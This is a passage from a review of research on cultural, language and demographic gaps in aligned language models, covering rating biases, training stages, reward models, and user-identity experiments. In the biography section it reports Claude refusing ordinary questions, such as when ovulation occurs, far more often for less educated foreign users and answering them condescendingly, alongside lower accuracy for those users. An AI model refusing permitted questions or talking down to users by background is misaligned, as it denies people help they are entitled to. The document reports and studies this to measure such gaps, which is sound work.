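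Subtracting each person's average score from their ratings removes differences in baseline, but it also removes any real difference in overall satisfaction. The adjusted scores can still show which answers a group prefers. To check whether groups use the rating scale differently, researchers can have all of them rate a few answers whose quality is not in dispute. If one group scores these lower too, scale use probably explains at least part of the gap.

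Pairwise votes avoid much of the problem. A rater who scores two answers 90 and 80 and another who scores them 60 and 55 both prefer the first answer. Groups can still differ in how readily they declare a tie, as Petrova and colleagues found for age, and they may understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the meaning varies by country, an apparent difference in preferences may come from the wording. Interviews with raters can reveal this, but consistency checks can't, because each rater may apply their own meaning consistently.

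### Variation within countries

Two national averages can differ even when a person's country is a weak predictor of their preferences. Suppose 55% of raters in one country and 45% in another prefer answer X. If the samples are the same size, country accounts for only 1% of the variance in individual choices. Guessing a rater's choice from their country would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the country.

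The difference could still matter for training. With the method and penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier worked example, a model that started from even odds would give X 88% of the time if tuned only on the first country's votes, and 12% of the time if tuned only on the second country's.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) provide a way to compare agreement within and between groups. For one of their datasets, 4,309 people in 21 countries judged whether social media posts were offensive. They calculated how much raters agreed with others in their region and with raters elsewhere, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then divided the first score by the second, so a ratio above 1 means that people agreed more with their own region.

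| Region | Agreement within region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

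Regional differences exist, but people disagreed a great deal even within their own region. The low agreement may partly reflect the choice of measure, since other measures gave higher values. Judging offensiveness is also a different task from choosing between chatbot answers. Still, the finding is consistent with *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), in which giving a model the raters' demographic groups did not significantly improve its predictions of their individual judgements of toxic content.

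Studies that examine many groups will find some gaps by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Testing 20 models in each of ten countries gives 200 comparisons, and about ten would look significant even if there were no real differences.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$. The $k$ smallest p-values count as significant. Six of the eight ratios in the table differ significantly from chance without the correction, but only three do with it (Sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe). The correction can also miss real differences, so the other three regions may well have distinct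 views.

### Checks for a sound study

The most useful check is to give every group the same prompts and the same candidate answers. If researchers assign these at random, differences in topic can't explain a gap between groups. But the prompts may not resemble what people in each country would ask. A study could therefore include both shared prompts and prompts that participants write, and report the results separately.

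Researchers also need to know how large a gap chance would produce. The win rates in two random groups of 100 people from the same population, with one vote each, will differ by 5.6 points on average. With eight such groups, the highest and lowest win rates will typically be about 14 points apart. The same problem affects studies that measure distances between answer distributions, because a distance cannot be negative and noise tends to increase it.

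Random groups of the same size as the real ones are a suitable baseline. Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, left the ratings unchanged and repeated the calculation many times. If a real group's result is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling should keep each person's ratings together, because they tend to be alike. Moondra and colleagues also compared language groups with random ones, but they could not keep each person's votes together because the Arena data do not identify voters.

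Asking the same person to rate the same answers twice shows how much of the disagreement between raters is random. This could help explain why raters in HH-RLHF disagree 37% of the time. If that were all random error, one person's first and second choices would also differ about 37% of the time. If it came from lasting differences in preference, people would rarely change their choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If such inconsistency is random, it makes group averages less precise but doesn't bias them. In a second dataset, however, more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. A group with more inconsistent raters could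 therefore appear more tolerant than it is. Demographics explained little or none of the inconsistency in that dataset, though, so it is less likely to account for a large gap between groups.

Finally, researchers should test group rankings on votes that they did not use to fit them. A ranking of 52 models has 51 adjustable score differences, so if a group cast only 50 votes, the ranking could match nearly all of them even if people had voted at random. Moondra and colleagues scored their rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them, which makes the rankings for small languages look more accurate than they probably are. Raj used separate ratings for fitting and testing. In one test, fitting the corrections to earlier ratings and predicting later ones reduced the improvement in accuracy only slightly, from 8.6% to 7.6%.

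Researchers can test claims about groups better by setting aside all the votes of some people in each group. If the group's own ranking predicts those people's choices better than the overall ranking does, the group probably has distinct preferences. To find out how well a model or remedy works for an unseen population, researchers have to leave a whole country or group out of training and test on its members.

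## Where in training the gap appears

Comparing a base model with its aligned version can show that a gap grew during alignment, but not during which step. To find the step, researchers also test the versions in between, such as the one after supervised fine-tuning. They can do this only when developers publish those versions, so the evidence comes from open models, many of them small.

### Dialects, languages and opinions in models from 2023

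Ryan and colleagues tested nine models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two were base models (Llama 2 and Mistral), and four were chat models built on them (Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr). The other three were the fine-tuned models that developers trained further to make Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. The study had no such model for Llama 2 Chat because Meta never released it. All nine models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest unless later tests agree with them.

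The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word without using certain other words, and a partner tries to guess it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each model read a conversation up to just before the correct guess and then had to supply the word. The base models were right about 5% (Llama 2) and 8% (Mistral) of the time, with little difference between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by the following percentage points:

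| Fine-tuned version of Mistral | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later tuned into Zephyr) | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (later tuned into Starling) | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

This step therefore widened the gap between American and Indian English by 14.1 points in one model and 16.0 in the other. The largest gap after all training was 17.1 points, so preference tuning can have added only a little. Preference tuning significantly improved Zephyr's accuracy on American English but did not significantly change Starling's accuracy in any dialect, although Starling's largest drop was in Nigerian English.

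The base models failed more than 90% of the time, so fine-tuning may have revealed this gap rather than created it. The American games may also have been easier, since each group gave its own hints. All the hints were good enough for a person, though, because Ryan and colleagues kept only games in which the human partner had found the word.

Two tests measured how alignment affected performance in nine languages. In one, models extracted answers from a passage, and in the other they answered multiple-choice questions about a text. Alignment improved the multiple-choice results in most languages and never made them significantly worse. On extraction, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr became significantly worse in six. Extraction scores in Bengali fell by 12.7 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7 for Zephyr, 8.2 for Tülu 2 and 0.8 for Starling. Since their Bengali multiple-choice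 scores did not fall significantly, the models probably still understood the language but became worse at producing answers in it.

The fine-tuning data probably caused the losses in Bengali and may also explain the differences between models. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. Tülu 2's developers also set out to build an English model, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages, mostly because they included ShareGPT, a collection of conversations posted by ChatGPT users. OpenChat's developers used ShareGPT too. OpenChat and Mistral SFT started from the same base model, but only OpenChat's multilingual results improved. Their datasets differed in more than language, so this comparison only suggests that the multilingual data helped. OpenChat's improvement does show that aligning a model need not make it worse in other languages.

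The third test used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Ryan and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options with the share of people who chose each one, then subtracted the model's similarity to each country from its similarity to the United States. From Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat, this difference rose from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The base model's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but the chat model's were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The other models showed similar trends. The differences for Germany, Australia and Brazil barely changed, so the shift was away from only some countries. No fine-tuned version of Llama 2 Chat was available to test, so nobody outside Meta can tell which training step caused the shift in that model.

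### Later and larger models

Three studies from 2026 repeat the comparison on newer models, and two of them include models of up to 72 billion parameters. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) examined which countries models mention when the choice is left open. They wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What values shape family life?", on topics from food to politics, and told the model to pick a place and answer briefly. Another model then identified the countries in each answer, and it agreed with a manual check in 98% of 264 cases.

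Eight deployed models first answered the questions in 24 languages. The answers were mostly about countries where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, Japan came up most often for five of the eight models and tied for first with the United States for another. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times in 10,560 answers.

To find out when this preference appears, the researchers compared base and tuned versions of eight open models in English. The tuned versions mentioned Japan and the United States more and most other countries less. For the OLMo models, from a developer that publishes every stage, they could also test the version after supervised fine-tuning. They measured how evenly a model spread its mentions by normalised entropy:

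$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i}{\log K},$$

where $p_i$ is country $i$'s share of the mentions and $K$ is presumably the number of countries mentioned, as is usual for this measure. A value of 1 means that every country on the list comes up equally often.

Tuned models often mention more countries than base models, and a long list of rarely mentioned countries lowers $H_{\text{norm}}$. To avoid this problem, the figures in brackets below give $K^{H_{\text{norm}}}$, the number of equally popular countries that would produce the same entropy.

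| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 (49) | 0.63 (24) | 0.64 (26) |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 (31) | 0.65 (26) | 0.71 (37) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 (33) | 0.66 (27) | 0.64 (22) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 (33) | 0.66 (24) | 0.68 (27) |

On both measures, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range in all four cases, and it usually had a larger effect than the later steps. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that later tuning barely reverses the narrowing. That conclusion is too strong for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose final version spread its mentions over more countries than the base model did, going by the bracketed figures. The final versions of both Gemma 2 models also spread their mentions over more countries than their base models did. The range shrank in the two largest models, from about 43 countries to 29 for Llama 3.1 70B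 and from 27 to 18 for Qwen2.5 72B.

A model's preference for Japanese examples doesn't measure how well it serves Japan, and may matter more to people in the many countries the model rarely mentions. The base models can only continue text, so they also received a differently worded prompt, which could account for some of the change.

The finding seems to conflict with other evidence that models treat the United States as the default. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the internal states of three models before and after a country was named. Naming the United States changed them least, which may mean it was already the default. Both results could be true, since a model might default to American norms when no country is given and still name Japan when someone asks for an example of a culture.

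*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested the default more directly with 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, asked in 12 languages without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, the 32 models tested, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the American answer 50% of the time on average. That answer would be right by coincidence about 26% of the time.

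They also compared base and tuned versions of models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave both versions the same three solved examples, unrelated to any country, so that the base models would answer the question. This largely avoids the problem in the dialect test, where the base models could hardly do the task. Tuned models still gave the American answer more often than base models in every model family, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones.

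However, much of the increase came from longer answers. Asked in Korean for the international dialling code, a tuned model might list the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Across all the models, 17.5% of responses added an American answer to a correct local one, and 6.5% replaced the local answer with the American one. An added answer is a minor nuisance, but a replaced one could leave someone with the wrong emergency number. Listing more options also made tuned models favour a language's dominant countries less, so a Spanish speaker in Bolivia was more likely to find the local answer in the list.

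*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven pairs of base and chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for favouritism between countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the model had to choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries and reversed the question to cancel out biases such as always choosing the first option. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China as a base model, but after tuning it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Three of the four Chinese models became more favourable to China after tuning, while all three Western models became less favourable.

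This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. If tuning moved models in random directions, at least six of the seven models would fit a pattern like this, or its opposite, about one time in eight. When Qwen was allowed to write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country, although the underlying probabilities still leaned towards China by about 2.3 to 1. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that the test missed.

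These last two studies compared only the first and last versions of each model, so they can trace the gap only to tuning as a whole. The dialect and country-choice studies also tested intermediate versions, and both point to supervised fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a model changes most at this stage, from continuing text to answering requests. It learns from the examples what a normal request and a good answer look like, and if nearly everyone in the dataset writes American English, it gets little practice with anyone else. If this is right, recruiting more diverse raters for preference tuning would leave much of the gap, and developers would also need more diverse requests and example answers.

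It is unclear how far this applies to the best current models, because their developers do not publish intermediate versions. These developers also use much more reinforcement learning than the makers of Zephyr or Tülu 2 did, so later training steps may matter more than they did in 2023.

### What reward models learn about cultures

Reward models are easier to study than preference tuning as a whole, because researchers can give them any two answers and see which one scores higher. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called CARB, with 8,576 prompts for ten cultures. Each culture is tied to one language, so "Arabic" and "Spanish" each cover many countries. The prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language use such as idioms. The values questions came from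 the World Values Survey, and the safety questions came from existing collections of toxic prompts.

For each prompt in CARB, the reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers created the right answer by giving a strong language model the prompt and reference material about the culture, and the wrong answers by giving models material about a different culture. This tests whether a reward model prefers the answer that fits the culture over fluent answers that fit another one. Human annotators checked 200 sets of answers per culture and agreed with more than 80% of the labels.

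The test covers two kinds of reward model. Classifiers output a single number, like the reward models described at the start. Generative reward models are chat models that receive the answers and write a judgement. The table gives the scores in per cent for the best model of each kind and for INF-ORM, a classifier with 70 billion parameters.

| Language | Qwen3-235B (generative) | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (classifier) | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (classifier) |
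|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4 | 78.1 | 75.3 |
| Chinese | 81.4 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| Thai | 79.8 | 73.6 | 68.6 |
| Vietnamese | 78.4 | 69.9 | 64.3 |
| Japanese | 78.1 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| Russian | 78.0 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Korean | 76.4 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Spanish | 72.0 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| English | 71.5 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Arabic | 69.9 | 67.6 | 66.9 |

The reward model INF-ORM scored highest in English and 13 points lower in Vietnamese, as one would expect from training mainly on English. Another reward model, Qwen3, scored lower in English than in Vietnamese. Each culture has its own questions, so a low score in one language may only mean its questions are harder. Comparing the two models in the same language is safer because the questions are the same. Qwen3 scored 14 points higher than INF-ORM in Vietnamese and 6 points lower in English, so the choice of reward model affects some groups much more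 than others.

All the leading reward models did well on safety but worst on values, where results also varied most between cultures. This may partly be a limitation of the test, because a national survey shows how opinion is divided, but a values question with one correct answer leaves out everyone who disagrees with that answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the scores depend on by editing answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Some edits changed the cultural fact, which should lower the score. (An invented example is changing "guests take off their shoes" to "guests keep their shoes on".) Others removed the culture's name, translated the answer or rephrased it, which should make little difference. The best reward models passed this test. The weaker ones' scores changed more with the wording, the language or the label than with the fact. A language model tuned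 on one of these weaker reward models could score well by mentioning a culture often, even if it got nothing right about it.

The proposed remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a generative reward model to write down, before judging the answers, what people in the culture would look for. The model gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. It also receives a bonus if its written criteria make the correct verdict more probable. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.6% to 78.8% and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 71.4% to 84.3%. The much larger Qwen3 scored 76.0% on the same questions.

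Most of the gain may come from the training data rather than the method. When the researchers retrained a rival 7-billion-parameter reward model on their data in a comparable way, its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, only 3.3 points below their own model's. On a more general multilingual test, the 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 77.1% to 80.4%. These results also don't show whether the method helps with cultures missing from the data.

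### Whose opinions and habits reward models pick up

Unlike CARB, which has right answers, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) looked at questions of opinion. It compared the scores of seven open reward models with the views of different groups in PRISM and in OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions. For each question, each reward model scored all the answer options, and these scores were converted into shares, just as the Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into probabilities. The closer these shares are to a group's actual answers, the better the reward model represents that group.

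Similarity depended more on the reward model than on the group. For all PRISM respondents together, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models, where 1 is a perfect match. But the reward models tended to rank groups in a similar order. On the US survey questions, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for US citizenship. The best-represented people were Southerners with less formal education. This is surprising because most raters in the early preference studies had degrees.

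A possible explanation is that the reward models scored the options almost equally. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for three options become shares of 37%, 33% and 30%. A reward model with scores this close will look most similar to whichever group has the most evenly divided answers, even if it has learned nothing about that group. This could also explain why different reward models agree on the order.

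Elle also prompted the reward models to represent a particular group, for instance by adding a short biography. This had very small effects and usually made the match worse. Naming the user's group is evidently not enough for reward models like these. They need training data that link groups to preferences, as in the method Conitzer and colleagues suggest. The seven reward models were available in 2024, and newer ones may respond better.

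Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how such preferences enter a reward model. They trained small reward models on PRISM and on the English part of the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. For each dataset, they repeated the training on 25 random selections of users, so that each comparison was included 20 times and left out five times. A comparison's memorisation score is the average probability that the models pick the preferred answer when they have seen the comparison, minus the average when they haven't. For example, averages of 0.95 and 0.60 give a score of 0.35.

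In PRISM, the best predictor of these results was which chatbot had written the answers. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots. When a user preferred an answer from an unpopular chatbot, the reward models usually predicted the wrong choice unless they had seen that comparison in training. They also relied on simple cues, such as whether the answer complied with the request. Such shortcuts work for most users but fail for those with unusual preferences, much as pooling does.

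In the five-country data, the reward models did much worse on new users who had at most completed secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this. Almost all these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education, so the apparent effect of education could come from another difference between the two rounds. The result still matters for developers who add an under-represented group late, because the reward models had been trained on ratings from other members of the group and still could not predict the preferences of new ones well.

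### Does a reward model's bias reach the tuned model?

The clearest evidence that it may not comes from Starling, whose developers released both the language model and the reward model they used to tune it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. They reversed the ranking for negative questions, such as which country people would never want to visit. On average, the reward model ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. Its ranking also closely matched Americans' ranking of about 20 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93.

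Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again by the probability that the tuned language model, Starling, assigned to each completed answer. This ranking was close to those of the base Mistral model and the other models built on it, but had little in common with the reward model's.

The limited set of requests used in training could explain why this result differs from the theory. In the exact solution of the RLHF problem, the log-probability of every answer changes in line with its reward, whatever the request. In practice, the reward model scores only the answers that the language model gives to the training requests. If none of those requests calls for opinions about countries, the way the reward model would score such opinions has no direct effect on training. The language model could still pick up the reward model's preferences indirectly from related requests, but apparently it did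 not.

When the training requests do cover the subject, the quality of the reward model matters. Zhang and colleagues tuned the same starting model with each of 17 reward models, using requests in many languages, and then tested the resulting models on cultural knowledge and on open questions about different cultures. Reward models with higher CARB scores produced better language models, and CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation. Scores on a general multilingual test of reward models explained less than 10%, so the effect isn't simply due to some reward models being better at everything. However, the tests measured overall cultural performance, not the gap between groups.

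So a reward model's bias can carry over to the tuned model, but finding a bias in a reward model does not show that this has happened. Whether it does depends largely on the requests used in tuning. A preference for long or compliant answers can affect almost any request, so it is more likely to carry over than an opinion about Morocco. Elle argues that reward models with the same rankings will produce the same language models, but the size of the score differences also matters, because it determines how far tuning moves the model from its starting point.

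A direct test would tune copies of one model with reward models that differ only in whose ratings they were trained on, then compare how well the tuned models serve each group. Elle proposed studying how reward models affect the language models trained with them, but lacked the computing power to do it.

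## Experiments that change the user's stated identity, dialect or language

A gap, whatever its cause, affects users only if the finished model answers them differently. Researchers can test this by sending a model the same request many times, changing only the information about the user, and comparing the answers. They can state who the user is, add a name, or write the request in a dialect, in imperfect English or in another language.

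These experiments keep the request the same, so a difference in the answers can't come from one group asking harder questions. When only the user's stated identity changes, it can't come from missing knowledge either. If a model reliably answers a science question correctly for one user and wrongly for another, it evidently has the information. Experiments that translate the request rule out less, because a model may have the information and still misinterpret the question.

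### A short biography before the question

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country. In one biography, Jimmy came from a small town in Texas and had little schooling. In another, Alexei wrote in halting English about his Russian village. The test used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. GPT-4, the 2024 version of Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 8B answered the questions with the biographies and, for comparison, without them.

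In one experiment, researchers wrote a more educated and a less educated version of an American user and of an Iranian user. They kept the hobbies the same and the wording very similar within each pair. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
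| Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's score on the science questions was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the more educated one, while the same gap for Iranian users was 25.5 points. Among the more educated users, being Iranian made almost no difference. If the effects of education and nationality had simply added up, Claude would have scored about 92% for the less educated Iranian user instead of 69%.

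GPT-4 showed no significant differences here. With another set of biographies, its score on the science questions fell by two to three points for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Llama 3's science score fell with every biography, by 21 points even for the more educated American. The extra text seems to have lowered Llama 3's score more than the user's background did.

Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans, 3.8% from more educated foreigners and 3.6% when no biography was given. The other two models refused less than 2% of questions from every group. Refusals did not count as correct answers, so they explain part of Claude's lower scores. Claude would not tell one less educated user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it answered that question for others.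 Among the Claude responses that Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked, they judged 43.7% of those to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to more educated users.

Some of these responses point to a flaw in the experimental design. Asked about investing, Claude wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It seems to have treated the biography as a character to play rather than a description of the person asking. A model playing an uneducated villager would get more questions wrong and copy the villager's English, even if it would not answer a real villager that way. It is unknown how much of the gap this explains.

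The results also rest on very few biographies per group. Asking many questions gives a precise result for Alexei's biography but not for less educated Russians in general, and the significance tests do not account for this. Llama 3 answered 89% to 90% of the science questions correctly for more educated Americans with biographies adapted from real doctoral students' web pages, but only 67% with the biography in the table. Claude scored about 80% for less educated Iranians in one experiment and 69% in another. Dozens of biographies per group would give a much more reliable estimate.

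Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may contribute to the gap. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, which could train a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. But the study did not include base models, so it can't show whether alignment caused the gap. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap on most of the science questions, since Claude answered 96% of them correctly without a biography.

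All three models are now far behind the best ones, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on newer models. The set-up is also unusual, as the researchers acknowledge. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, and biographies written by a language model tend towards caricature. But chatbots that remember facts about a user between conversations do receive similar information.

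### Names, and keeping answers stable

A name is a more natural cue, since some chatbots ask for or remember it. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examined whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name. Earlier work had mostly looked at fairness to third parties, such as job applicants whose CVs a model assesses. This study looked at fairness to the user because people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

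When the researchers changed the user's name but kept the requests the same, the distribution of ChatGPT's answers changed. Such a change could be harmless, such as a different example or tone, so the study concentrated on differences in quality, such as accuracy, and on harmful stereotypes. Small differences can matter when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, none of whom see the answers that people with other names receive. However, names are imprecise evidence about countries because they can also suggest gender, religion, age and ethnicity.

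In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to keep a model's answers stable when the user's stated identity changes. They used three open models and 18 identities, which covered education, religion, race, employment, age and gender but not country or English proficiency. Their prompt stated the identity briefly, using a form that earlier work had found models do not mistake for their own role.

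On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B differed by up to 3.8 points between user identities. Simple classifiers trained to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activity were 86% to 87% accurate whatever the identity. This suggests that identity affects how the model answers but not the information it holds. That interpretation fits the biography results but isn't conclusive, because a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use when it answers.

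The method removes irrelevant statements about the user's identity from a request before the model answers it. A program finds these statements, and a language model judges whether removing them would change the information needed. If a high school student asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the method removes the mention of high school and keeps "Jewish". The model then answers this neutral version of the request. An optional last step adapts the answer's style to the user. If this changes the meaning, the user gets the neutral answer instead.

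To measure variation, Zhang and colleagues took the average distance between each identity's score $s_i$ and the mean score $\bar{s}$:

$$\mathrm{PB}=\frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}|s_i-\bar{s}|.$$

Their method reduced this variation by 77% on average across four tests. It had almost no effect on quality, with Llama 3.3 scoring 80.5% on TruthfulQA compared with 80.3% when the prompt stated no identity. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity was less reliable. It reduced the average variation on three tests but increased it by 32% on the fourth, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests.

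The percentage makes the improvement sound larger than it was. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, the average distance was already below one point. The largest was 4.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B on difficult exam questions, and the method cut it to 0.3. A big reduction is also to be expected, because all users send nearly the same request once the method removes the identity. Deciding what to remove is harder, and human checkers agreed with 98.8% of the 500 rewritten requests they inspected.

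Variation in accuracy is clearly a problem when the right answer is the same for everyone, as with the science questions. Other answers should depend on the user. A school pupil may want a simpler explanation than a researcher, and tenants in different countries need different legal advice because different laws apply. Models can also adapt too little, as Mor-Lan and colleagues found when models gave American answers to questions in other languages.

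### Imperfect English and dialect

Removing statements about identity doesn't help when a model can infer a user's background from how they write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how the quality of a user's English affects models' responses. They used a language model to translate real chatbot requests from Chinese into English at set skill levels, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) in each of five areas: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 34 open models 5,000 of the translations, all of them writing tasks such as drafting a message or editing a text.

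Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Scores were 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each extra level of skill in an area. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the relationship is a straight line, going from the lowest to the highest level in the area with the largest effect would add about 0.42 points, as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

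The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes, but their answers did mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary. This is unfortunate for people who use a chatbot to make up for limited English.

Requests that score low for content are vague or underdeveloped and would probably get worse answers even in perfect English, so not all of the loss is due to poor fluency. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but better grammar went with worse ones. The model that scored the answers agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of 0.55), and errors written by a language model may differ from those of real learners. All the translated requests were originally in Chinese, so speakers of other languages could see different effects.

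Speaking a dialect is different from making mistakes. Jimmy's biography combined Texan speech with a stated lack of schooling, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The word-game test by Ryan and colleagues used real speakers, but the requests differed between dialects. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a dialect is to have its speakers write the same requests in that dialect and the one it is being compared with, without changing the meaning.

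### The same questions in another language

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% about Ethiopian culture. These figures match those in *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Its 500 questions are about everyday matters, such as what preschool children usually have as a snack. Native speakers in 16 countries and regions answered them, usually five people for each question, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs.

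The 79% and 12% are averages over 16 models from 2024 or earlier. The models answered questions about the United States in English and questions about Ethiopia in Amharic, so the gap combines weak knowledge of Ethiopia with weak Amharic. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) provides newer results that separate the two effects. The table shows the percentage of the original questions that GPT-4.1 (April 2025) answered correctly.

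| Country or region | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 80.2 |
| United Kingdom | – | 77.4 |
| China | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Greece | 69.4 | 64.2 |
| Azerbaijan | 68.4 | 61.8 |
| Algeria | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Assam (India) | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Ethiopia | 35.4 | 42.2 |

GPT-4.1 scored 44.8 points lower on Ethiopia in Amharic than on the United States in English. Asking about Ethiopia in English raised the score by only 6.8 points, so most of the gap comes from the subject, not the language. For China, Greece and Azerbaijan, scores were higher in the local language than in English, although in 2024 models had on average done better on Azerbaijan in English. English isn't always the strongest language on other tasks either. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) cites a study of 26 languages in which models were better overall at finding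 information in long texts in Polish, Russian and the Romance languages than in English.

Results for later models are harder to interpret because the organisers suspect that these models had trained on the original questions and answers, which had been public since 2024. One team combined GPT-5.2 with a search of a cultural knowledge base and scored 97.8% on Ethiopia and 100% on China. When the organisers collected new answers in other countries, the same system averaged 59.5%, no better than GPT-4.1. It scored 82% on Singapore in English but 32% on Morocco in Arabic, so models of that generation still had large gaps.

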